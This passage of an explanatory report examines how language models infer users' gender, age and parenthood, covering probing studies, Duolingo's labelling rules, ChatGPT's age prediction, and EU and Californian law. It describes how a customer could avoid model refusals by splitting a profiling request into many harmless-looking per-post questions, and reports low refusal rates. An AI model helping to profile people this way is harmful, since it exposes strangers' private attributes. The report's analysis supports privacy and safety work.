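Garg calculated floors for the four attributes in the Llama-2-Chat study using a classifier that saw only short sequences of letters or words. The floors were between 0.92 and 0.98, and the probes' scores were within the margin of error of them. An LLM had written the users' messages, following instructions that made the attribute show in the text. When the simple classifier was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its scores dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of its success came from recognizing a particular model's writing habits. Garg concludes that the probes neither prove nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users' attributes.

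This weakens the claim that chat models build an internal picture of their users. The privacy risk remains, because a classifier that finds the attribute in the text can profile users without access to a chat model's internals.

Writing style may influence these models more than a user's name does. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes on a small Llama model detected language features associated with gender with over 96% accuracy, through to its last layer. They detected the gender of the name a user signed off with at only about 72% accuracy. The style also changed the model's answers, while the name had no effect. A model can therefore respond to a cue associated with gender even when nobody has asked it to label anyone. This is different from working out the user's gender, since men and women can both write in either style.

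The best evidence on real users comes from *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), which used two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. Probes on two chat models generally did better than guessing in some of the later layers, but their scores stayed low. For one model, macro-F1 was mostly below 0.3 on the larger collection when the probes had to distinguish all the groups.

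They also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to choose an option for each attribute after reading a single conversation. The table compares its F1 scores on some of the attributes with the scores from always choosing the most common group.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
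| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi K2.6 beat the simple guess on only two of the seven attributes tested, gender and English proficiency. GPT-4 did far better at inferring the sex of Reddit users, but it had all of a user's comments and was scored only on users whose sex a human reader could tell. Kimi K2.6 was given one conversation per person and had to answer for every person. The researchers had also switched off its extended reasoning to save computing, so its best performance may be higher.

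The same study measured whether users' attributes changed the advice that chat models gave. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the average gap between the most distant groups was about $360, while individual conversations could shift the figure by up to $20,000. Conversation topics, such as travel or a job search, predicted the advice much better than users' attributes did. The model may be responding to the topic without inferring anything about the user, but groups tend to discuss different topics, so they can still get slightly different advice.

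### When the labels only go into a prompt

Gao and colleagues didn't train any model on WhoSaidIt. Duolingo preferred to prompt existing LLMs rather than fine-tune them, because many combinations of language and label have few positive examples, and because its experts can change a rule once and give the new version to both annotators and models.

Prompting changes none of the model's parameters, so overlearning in Song and Shmatikov's sense can't occur. The labels are used to write the rule and check the answers. But nothing limits the model's other abilities either, including its ability to infer attributes from text, which it had learned before Duolingo wrote its first rule.

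Gao and colleagues' comparison of prompts with and without the detailed rules supports this. The table gives F1 for texts that have the label.

| Label | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rules | Claude, without | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rules | Gemini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| female | 93.3% | 87.2% | 77.9% | 56.4% |
| elderly | 89.4% | 83.2% | 64.0% | 37.0% |
| parent | 85.5% | 82.8% | 70.1% | 59.5% |
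| meat-eater | 83.4% | 71.5% | 83.0% | 24.0% |

Claude could already recognise most female, elderly and parent speakers, and it mainly learned from the rules which borderline cases Duolingo counts. Gemini depended on the rules far more, especially for "meat-eater", which Duolingo defines unusually. Gemini's lower scores don't show that it is worse at inferring attributes in general, since a guess that breaks Duolingo's rules can still be right about a real writer.

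Someone could still train a model on the public part of WhoSaidIt, and Gao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as future work. The release has 3,600 examples, but only 69 texts in the "female" file are labeled female, and only 171 in the "parent" file are labeled parent. Fine-tuning an LLM on so few sentences might make it better at predicting these labels and worse at some other tasks. This probably wouldn't remove the abilities the model gained from its general training, and anyone with the parameters could fine-tune it again for a different purpose.

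A company that only prompts a model through a provider's service normally can't see the model's representations, so it can't attach a probe to them, but it doesn't need to because it can ask the model about the author directly. The answer can also contain more than the label, such as the short reason that the "meat-eater" prompts require. If a prompt for "adult" also required a reason, the one given for "As his mother, I signed the form" would probably be that the speaker is a mother. A file of "adult" labels would then also record her gender and that she has a son, unless the company kept the scores and deleted the reasons.

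## What changes when the system runs on real people's text

Since July 2025, Duolingo has used LLMs to tag its practice sentences, with prompts based on the revised rules. This takes about three hours, down from the two weeks its annotators needed. Each input is a short text from a course, and Duolingo uses the tags to choose a character or stock photograph to go with it. A mistake by the model may match a text with the wrong character, such as a vegetarian with a sentence about ordering a steak.

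Gao and colleagues expect the system to grow with the app. They tested the revised rules in 11 languages, but the workflow came from a collection that covers 22. Duolingo may therefore rely on the rules in languages where their accuracy is unknown, which is a small risk when the characters are fictional.

### From labelling to profiling in three changes

Suppose Duolingo ran the same model and prompts on messages that learners write. A learner of French writes "Mes petits-enfants jouent" ("My grandchildren are playing"), and the model returns "elderly" and "adult". Those labels follow the rules for the sentence, but the learner may be a 19-year-old trying out words from the last lesson. A man who writes "Je suis végétarienne" may have used the feminine ending by mistake, so even grammar, normally some of the best evidence of gender, becomes unreliable.

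Running the system on real learners' answers already creates a privacy risk, because learners may not expect software to analyse what they write. But if Duolingo only counts the labels to find out, for example, which exercises get people talking about their families, and then deletes the labels, it hasn't evaluated any learner.

If the system saves each label to the learner's account, content labelling becomes profiling. The label "elderly", which described a sentence, is now a prediction about a user, even if no employee ever reads it. The model, the prompt and the error rate stay the same. Saved labels also accumulate. In the earlier forum example, software that mislabelled one sentence in a thousand still flagged 18% of non-parents after 200 sentences each.

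The last change is that the system acts on the record, for example by showing toy adverts to "parents" or moving "children" to a restricted version of the app. Mistakes now have consequences for the learner. Telling a model to answer 1 if unsure makes sense when the worst result is an unused line about steak, but here it would put adults in the children's version.

A chatbot that labels a message as a child's and immediately changes its reply has profiled the writer, even if it keeps no record. Saving the label matters because it ties the result to a person, and using it immediately to make a decision about that person does the same.

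### Errors on unfamiliar writing

A model's accuracy on one kind of writing is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) trained classifiers on two English collections, social media conversations from PAN's 2013 contest and blogs from 2004, and tested each classifier on both. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that was usually the best of the seven they tried.

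| | Trained on the same source | Trained on the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, conversations | 64% | 55% |
| Gender, blogs | 79% | 69% |
| Age group, conversations | 65% | 37% |
| Age group, blogs | 76% | 38% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy for gender, and always naming the most common of the three age groups gives between 33% and 42%, depending on the test. Some of what RoBERTa had learned about gender carried over, especially from conversations to blogs, but almost nothing it had learned about age did. BERT, an older model, reached 50% on age in conversations. A developer who tested an age classifier only on blogs would expect it to be right three times in four, but it would be right about one time in three on conversations.

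Differences in style between men and women, or between age groups, often didn't hold from one collection to the other. Errors were also common on topics that mostly one group wrote about. For instance, the software may label a man who writes about shopping as a woman. Such errors mainly affect people whose topics are unusual for their gender or age, and the software would misclassify the same people every time it ran.

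These classifiers learned to infer gender and age from a single source, so their figures don't carry over to an LLM that works from an instruction. A newer test suggests that LLMs do better. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues for training and testing software that decides whether a speaker is under 18. The training dialogues all contain an explicit sign of the speaker's stage of life, while the test dialogues only imply it. A Chinese version of RoBERTa, trained on the explicit dialogues, reached an F1 of 0.65 on the implicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which received only instructions, reached 0.86.

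The same rule also reveals more in some languages than in others. Gao and colleagues found that agreement (kappa) between Duolingo's old gender labels and the revised ones was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. They attribute this to differences in how annotators had inferred gender. Annotators working in Italian probably had to guess less, since a woman who writes "Sono stanca" ("I'm tired") marks her gender in the adjective. If Duolingo ran its rules on learners' messages, it would therefore record the gender of many people writing in Italian and of far fewer writing in English.

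A good overall score can hide poor results for one group. Suppose a service mislabels 30% of users who write in a particular dialect and 5% of everyone else. If one user in twenty writes in that dialect, the overall error rate is only 6.25%. Törnberg's results on African American Vernacular English make this a realistic worry. Evaluating models separately in each language, as Gao and colleagues advise, would not reveal the problem, because both groups write in English.

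### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI deliberately makes all three of the hypothetical changes in ChatGPT. Its software analyses how real users behave, attaches a predicted age category to their accounts, and changes what those accounts can do.

OpenAI's age prediction system uses conversation topics, times of activity, the age of the account, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI gives no weights for these signals, so it is unclear how much a prediction depends on text. A prediction can change at any time and can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. When the system isn't confident, OpenAI applies the protections for teenagers.

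People who say they are 13 to 17 and people the system estimates to be under 18 both get the teen version of ChatGPT. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, called it their "default experience" in an interview quoted in *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). The teen version restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things, and shows more frequent reminders to take a break. Anyone the system moves out of the adult version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using the account in the meantime.

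### Missed teenagers and misplaced adults

OpenAI's system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At that rate, it could misclassify 12 million of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be completely foolproof. The figure predates the teen version's launch in August, and the error rate may have changed since.

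TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system takes some adults for teenagers, but there is no comparable figure for how often this happens. Even a low rate would affect many people. The table assumes 900 million adult users, 100 million teenagers, and a system that finds 88% of the teenagers.

| Adults wrongly flagged | Number of adults | Share of flagged users who are teenagers |
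|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

Many teenagers have already given their real age, so the share of adults among the accounts that OpenAI moves based on a prediction alone would be higher than the table suggests.

The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media tried to trigger the age prediction from outside. For its *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. The accounts stayed in the adult version throughout, even though the chatbot's replies took the stated age into account. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly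 different stages of growing."

A few accounts used for a week can't show how many teenagers the system misses, and it may need a longer history before it overrides a stated age. But in this test, saying outright in several chats that the user was a teenager was not enough. Duolingo's "child" label would apply to "I'm 13" from that sentence alone. A system that relied only on such statements would have flagged the testers and needed far less information about everyone else. It would also have missed every teenager who never mentions their age, and it would need to recognise when an adult is quoting a child or writing a story.

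### Child safety against privacy

One reason to predict users' ages is that users can easily lie about them. Common Sense Media's testers were asked for their age when they signed up for ChatGPT, but never for proof. If OpenAI relied on stated ages, its protections for teenagers would reach only those who told the truth. The company justifies treating teenagers differently by citing research on how they differ from adults in impulse control, risk perception, susceptibility to peers and emotional regulation.

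Regulators and courts add pressure. By October 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Fowler counted at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide.

OpenAI could check everyone's age instead, which would probably miss fewer teenagers. But every adult would then have to hand over a selfie or a document. The best privacy argument for prediction is that it limits this requirement mostly to the people it flags.

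The benefit also depends on how well the teen version serves the teenagers placed in it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Common Sense Media ran the same 201 prompts, which psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource, on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes.

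However, age prediction applies to adults who have done nothing to invite it, and they have to correct its errors. An adult misclassified as a minor has to send a selfie or an ID to Persona, the outside company that runs the checks. Biometric Update criticises OpenAI for calling this process "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometric. OpenAI doesn't receive the selfie or the ID, but it receives a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona. To correct a guess, the user may therefore have to give OpenAI a verified fact more precise than the guess.

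Verification is also the main way to stop the predictions, since OpenAI no longer runs them once an account is verified. Not every account is eligible for verification. Users can also object by email.

The same label can also acquire new uses. OpenAI uses it protectively when it promises on its help page not to show adverts in accounts it predicts belong to teenagers, though Common Sense Media found that the company's privacy and legal documents don't prohibit such adverts. OpenAI also planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text chats, which required telling adults from minors. In early March 2026 it postponed that mode indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult today gets fewer break reminders and goes without some content limits. With an adult mode, the same teenager could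 have got erotica, so an error rate that was tolerable for one use might not be for the other.

On balance, the case for predicting age here is much stronger than for most other attributes. The decision is reversible, OpenAI tells the people it moves, and adults who are moved can still use the service. If an advertiser secretly labelled accounts by parenthood, there would be none of these safeguards and no child-safety benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

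### Judging age from a conversation alone

A chatbot built into another company's app may have only the current conversation to work from, with no account history. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for this situation. The software first checks whether the request calls for an age estimate, and school vocabulary or an emotional tone alone is not enough. It then ties each cue to the speaker and ignores cues about someone's child, memories of school and quoted passages. Direct evidence must be a short quotation that a program can find in the dialogue. If the evidence is insufficient, the software returns "not a minor", which the researchers say doesn't verify that the speaker is an adult.

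With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached a precision of 0.936 and a recall of 0.904, compared with 0.832 and 0.882 with only a direct instruction. Removing the requirement for traceable evidence lowered recall to 0.861 and barely changed precision. The requirement therefore helped the model find minors, perhaps because it had to collect weak cues from several parts of the conversation.

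Half of the test dialogues had a speaker under 18, which is more than most services would see. The published figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 6.2% of adults. If only one user in ten were a minor, precision would be

0.1 × 0.904 / (0.1 × 0.904 + 0.9 × 0.062) ≈ 0.62,

so nearly four in ten flagged users would be adults. The result could also be better, because the researchers deliberately chose adults who resemble teenagers, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams. Both the speakers and their conversations are synthetic, and real teenagers may leave different cues.

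People find the task hard too. Fifty adults read 40 of the dialogues, most of them chosen for difficulty, and got 72.6% right on average. On the five borderline cases they got 54.8% right, which is close to chance. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the output alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and want human review and an appeal to be available in uncertain cases. Human review will help less than expected if the reviewer sees only the same conversation.

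### Detecting drift from the stated task

An accuracy test can't detect the change from labelling to profiling, because the model may be the same before and after. To detect it, an operator has to log where each text came from, what task the request was for and where the label went. For Duolingo, the simplest alarm would go off when a request contains a learner's message or when someone tries to save a label with an account number. The company could block both in software instead of relying on an employee to read the log.

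The operator should also test which requests for inferring an attribute the system accepts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 480 requests, half of which justified estimating someone's age. They had an LLM revise the instruction that governs this decision, and the system then accepted 86.1% of the justified held-out requests, up from 71.5%. Precision fell by less than one point. This is an improvement for a child-safety tool, but if a company's test contained few requests that the system should reject, the company could widen the system's use in the same way without any score getting worse.

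The system needs to be tested on a fixed set of sentences whenever its rules or model change. "My wife is smart" should never produce "male", "Her mum drives a red car" should never produce "parent", and "The bus is late again" should produce nothing. Zhang and colleagues use a similar check in their method, where an LLM proposes edits to the instructions and the software rejects any edit that lowers F1 on the validation data or fails other checks, including whether the output still has the right format. It rejected 14 of 25 proposals. People then receive a list of what changed, including individual predictions. A fixed set catches only the errors that somebody thought to test for, so auditors need to keep adding cases from new samples.

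Counting labels can reveal an unannounced change. If 4% of course sentences normally get "female", a batch of 10,000 should contain about 400, and chance alone will rarely move the count outside 360 to 440. A jump to 600 after a model update means that either the sentences have changed or the model has begun to assign the label without enough evidence. Running an old batch through the new model would distinguish the two. The operator should count labels separately for each language, since a rise in one can cancel out a fall in another.

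Quotations make individual labels easier to audit. A program can check that the quoted words occur in the text, and a person can check whether the quotations in a sample are about the speaker. With real users, however, a file of those quotations would contain the most revealing things they had written. An operator could delete the quotations after the audit and keep the totals and the version of the rule.

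Appeals provide some of the missing error rates for age prediction. If a service moves 100,000 accounts into its teen version and 20,000 of the owners then prove they are adults, at least 20% of the moves were wrong. The true rate will be higher, because some adults won't send a selfie to a company they have never heard of. Appeals don't measure how many teenagers the service missed, because those teenagers have no reason to appeal. A service could estimate that number only with test accounts like Common Sense Media's, run for longer, or with a sample of users whose ages it already knows. OpenAI has promised not to run predictions on verified accounts, so it would have to ask verified users to take part.

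## Limits on use: law, licences, provider rules and rewriting

Logs and alarms can help a willing company keep its labelling system to its stated task, but they don't stop a company that wants to profile its users or an outsider who runs the same model on strangers' posts. The law, licences and AI providers' rules can restrict both, and writers can use software to change their text before anyone else reads it.

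### Profiling under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It defines profiling as the automated use of such data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour.

The label "elderly" is personal data when it is saved to a learner's account, even if it is wrong, but not when it is attached to a cartoon grandmother's line. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, so personal data includes opinions as well as facts.

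The law covers a forum post written under a username if someone could identify the writer by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. LLM agents can now identify some forum users for a few dollars each, so the law probably covers more pseudonymous writing than it did when it was passed.

The GDPR doesn't forbid profiling as such. Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)* explains that profiling that doesn't lead to a decision about the person is subject only to the regulation's general rules. Under these rules, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It must also tell people what it is doing and give them a copy of their data on request. If it profiles them for direct marketing and they object, it has to stop.

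### Automated decisions and new purposes

Article 22 sets stricter rules for decisions based solely on automated processing. People have the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

Recital 71 in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, gives recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusal of online credit as examples of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Showing someone a toy advert wouldn't normally qualify. Moving an adult into the teen version of ChatGPT is harder to classify, because it restricts what they can do but they can reverse it.

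Article 22 can cover a company that produces a score but leaves the final decision to someone else. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a broker that sells employers a score for how likely an applicant is to have children.

Purpose limitation applies even when there is no decision. A company may collect data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people and any safeguards. Suppose a language app collects learners' sentences to mark their exercises. Counting how many sentences mention families, to improve the course, is close to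 that purpose, but labelling learners as parents to sell advertising isn't and would almost certainly require their consent.

### When an inference counts as sensitive

Gender, age, parenthood and personality are not among the GDPR's special categories of data, usually called sensitive data, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists these categories as health, sex life, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, political views, religion and similar beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

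Labels that are not sensitive data can still reveal sensitive data. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their spouse's or partner's name for publication online. It held that the names were sensitive data because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from them. Under Duolingo's rules, "My husband burned the toast" gets no gender label, and the sentence alone does not reveal the writer's sexual orientation. If the writer's account is also labelled "male", the sentence and the label together reveal it.

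Pregnancy also counts as health data, so a list of expectant parents needs much stronger justification than a list of people who already have children, which isn't health data. The rule also covers people listed by mistake, because in a 2023 case about Meta the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. It is less clear whether a neuroticism score is health data. The score measures a personality trait, but a company that used it to single out people with anxiety disorders would be inferring something about their health.

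One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The Court of Justice reads it narrowly, so it may not cover everything posted on an open forum. In 2024, the court ruled that a man's public reference to his homosexuality didn't permit Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation to target adverts at him. Someone who only posts hints about an illness has an even stronger argument against such processing, since they never said they were ill.

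### Whom the GDPR binds

The GDPR binds companies and most public bodies in the EU, and foreign companies that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It exempts purely personal activities, so someone who quietly profiles a neighbour may fall outside it, though stalking laws could still apply. Police forces have separate rules, and national security is largely outside EU law. The GDPR also does not stop American officials from screening visa applicants' posts under American law.

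Enforcement against companies abroad is also difficult. Authorities in several EU countries have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, but it has disputed that the GDPR applies to it. An operator with no office or assets in Europe that profiles forum users could take the same position.

### The GDPR changes that are still pending

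In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of early December 2026, none of the amendments is law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has also agreed on a position.

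Three of the proposed changes matter for attribute inference. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that could not identify the person, even if someone else could. A firm that labelled pseudonymous accounts could then have argued that its labels were outside the GDPR. White reports that the Council rejected the change.

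The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the current article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new version would state when automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let companies reuse data for research without the usual compatibility test, and it would broaden the definition of research, which EDRi says could then cover commercial AI development. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of research.

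The proposal could also make it harder for people to find out what a company has inferred about them. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. It mentions Uber drivers who used requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. Someone whose employer had labelled them from their messages would need the same kind of request to find out.

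### Why the AI Act's biometric rules don't reach plain text

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups. Its definitions of both cover only systems that use biometric data, meaning data, such as facial images, obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* both explain that the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. Under the Commission's guidelines, what someone writes isn't biometric data, but the law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns as biometric data. The ban therefore applies to an employer's software if it infers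 anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but not if it infers anger from the words.

The guidelines' text example concerns emotions, but the rules on biometric categorisation depend on the same definition of biometric data, so software that infers gender from a forum post should fall outside them too. The Commission's treatment of text makes it difficult to argue successfully that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, even though style can help identify an author.

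The ban on biometric categorisation wouldn't apply to inferring gender or age, even from audio, because it covers only attempts to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. Software that infers a speaker's sex from their voice would more likely count as high-risk, a category that the Act permits but regulates closely.

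### Which parts of the AI Act do reach text

Several other rules in the Act apply whatever kind of data the software uses. One bans using only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Another bans some social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A landlord who refused tenants because software had judged them unreliable from their gaming chats might break this rule.

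Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, creditworthiness checks, and the assessment of visa and asylum applications. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, but it always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. For example, a recruiter whose software only sorts job applications by the language they are written in could claim the exemption. If the software also labels applicants as parents, the exemption no longer applies, however simple the label is.

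Advertising isn't in Annex III. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting adverts through profiling based on sensitive data, and from showing profile-based adverts to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The GDPR is therefore the main law that applies when advertisers target adults whom a model has labelled as parents.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, has already amended the AI Act. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III, which include risk management, human oversight and accuracy testing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A hiring tool that profiles applicants doesn't have to meet them until then. If a private company starts using such a tool before that date, the duties will apply only if the tool's design changes significantly.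 Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The amendments added bans, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The amendments don't extend the biometric rules to text. They change the article on high-risk classification only for safety components of products, so the rule on profiling is unchanged.

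A new Article 4a lets more companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias. This could help with errors like those Törnberg found for African American Vernacular English, since testing for them on real users may require knowing the users' ethnicity. The company must first show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. It can't share the sensitive data with anyone and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Apart from this article and one on supervised testing, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

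The AI Act applies to companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. It exempts military and national security uses, and people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. A "parent" label or an extraversion score saved to a customer's profile clearly fits this definition.

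The state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see such inferences, even those the business generated itself. This includes inferences drawn from public sources such as forum posts, although information that people have made public is itself largely exempt. Customers can also tell the business not to sell an inference.

Getting an inference deleted is harder, because the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person. A company might have to show a customer the label "parent" and still be allowed to keep it. The rules for data brokers are stricter. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that Californians make through a single state website. The requests also cover inferences drawn from data bought elsewhere.

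From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software to replace human judgment in significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must also give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Advertising doesn't count as a significant decision.

The law applies to companies that do business in California and either earn more than about $26.6 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. It doesn't apply to government agencies, most non-profit organisations or private individuals.

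### Fictional sentences and users' messages

The table shows how these rules apply to Duolingo's current use of its labels and to a hypothetical company that runs the same prompts on users' messages and saves the results to their accounts.

| Rule | Fictional sentences | Users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, profiling | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Doesn't apply | Applies if software alone decides something significant, such as a job application |
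| GDPR, purpose limitation | Doesn't apply | The new use must be compatible with the original one, or the company needs consent or a specific law |
| GDPR, sensitive data | Doesn't apply | Applies if the labels reveal, for example, a pregnancy or sexual orientation |
| AI Act, biometric rules | Don't apply | Don't apply to plain text |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Don't apply | Apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring |
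| California, inferences | Don't apply | Apply to businesses above the thresholds |

All the entries in the middle column depend on the speakers being fictional. If Duolingo added real learners' sentences to the collection, it would have to check whether anyone could identify the writers, even if the labels stayed the same.

A company that runs the messages through the model is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, even if it only counts the labels and then deletes them.

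### Licences that forbid profiling

Licences can restrict uses that the law allows. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, forbids using it in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes to predict, for example, that someone will commit fraud. This includes predictions made by "text profiling". The licence also forbids uses that harm people based on their predicted personality characteristics. Anyone who redistributes the model must impose the same restrictions.

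Meta's policy for its Llama models bars users from inferring private or sensitive information about individuals, including demographic information, unless they have the legal right to do so. Because of that exception, the policy is little stricter than the law in places that regulate inference, and it may forbid almost nothing in places with weak privacy laws.

Restrictions can also apply to the text being analysed. X has long forbidden developers from deriving or storing certain sensitive facts about its users, such as their health, religion or political affiliation. Neither X's list nor the GDPR's includes gender, age or parenthood.

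A licence binds the people who accept it, and the licensor has to discover a violation and act on it. The licensor is unlikely to discover one when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer and publishes nothing. Courts have had few chances to decide how far such restrictions are enforceable.

The simplest way to avoid a restrictive licence is to choose another model. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause against profiling, and they were among the better performers when Makhlouf and colleagues tested small models on attribute inference. Similarly, a licence for WhoSaidIt could forbid training a profiling tool on the dataset, but someone who wanted such a tool would have little need for the dataset. Gao and colleagues' advice about real individuals is weaker still, since it doesn't bind anyone who downloads the data.

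### Provider rules and refusals

Companies that run models on their own servers can see requests and close accounts, so they can enforce their rules more easily than a licensor can. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling them and inferring sensitive attributes. They also forbid inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers an employer who infers emotions from emails. Anthropic's 2025 policy bars customers from scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent.

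These policies bind customers, not the providers. OpenAI itself sorts users by predicted age, and the limits on this come from the law and the company's promises to users.

Models rarely refuse requests that the policies prohibit. In the 2023 tests by Staab and colleagues, even the models that refused most often refused only about a tenth of prompts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such requests still don't trigger refusals, because the prompts look harmless. In its tests on one set of synthetic comments, GPT-4o inferred 71.2% of attributes correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.4%, so they refused at most 28.8% and 31.6% of the time. The real refusal rates must be lower, because some of the answers were wrong.

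Training models to refuse more often would create other problems. A teacher who asks whether a sample dialogue suits a child and a stalker who asks whether a stranger is a child may send nearly identical requests. Customers could also avoid asking for a profile directly. Duolingo asks questions like "Does this text show that the speaker is a parent?" about its fictional sentences, and a customer could ask the same question about a thousand posts by one person, then combine the answers on their own computer. To notice this, the provider would have to monitor its customers more closely, looking for patterns across their requests.

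Large customers may be able to negotiate different terms, and anyone can switch to a downloaded model. Provider rules therefore work best against people who depend on a particular service and use it openly enough for the provider to see what they are doing. The users OpenAI banned for seeking monitoring tools fit that description.

### Rewriting text to mislead the model

All these controls depend on someone else to obey or enforce a rule. Writers can instead change their text before posting it. Yan and colleagues' system, TRACE-RPS, combines two ways of doing this.

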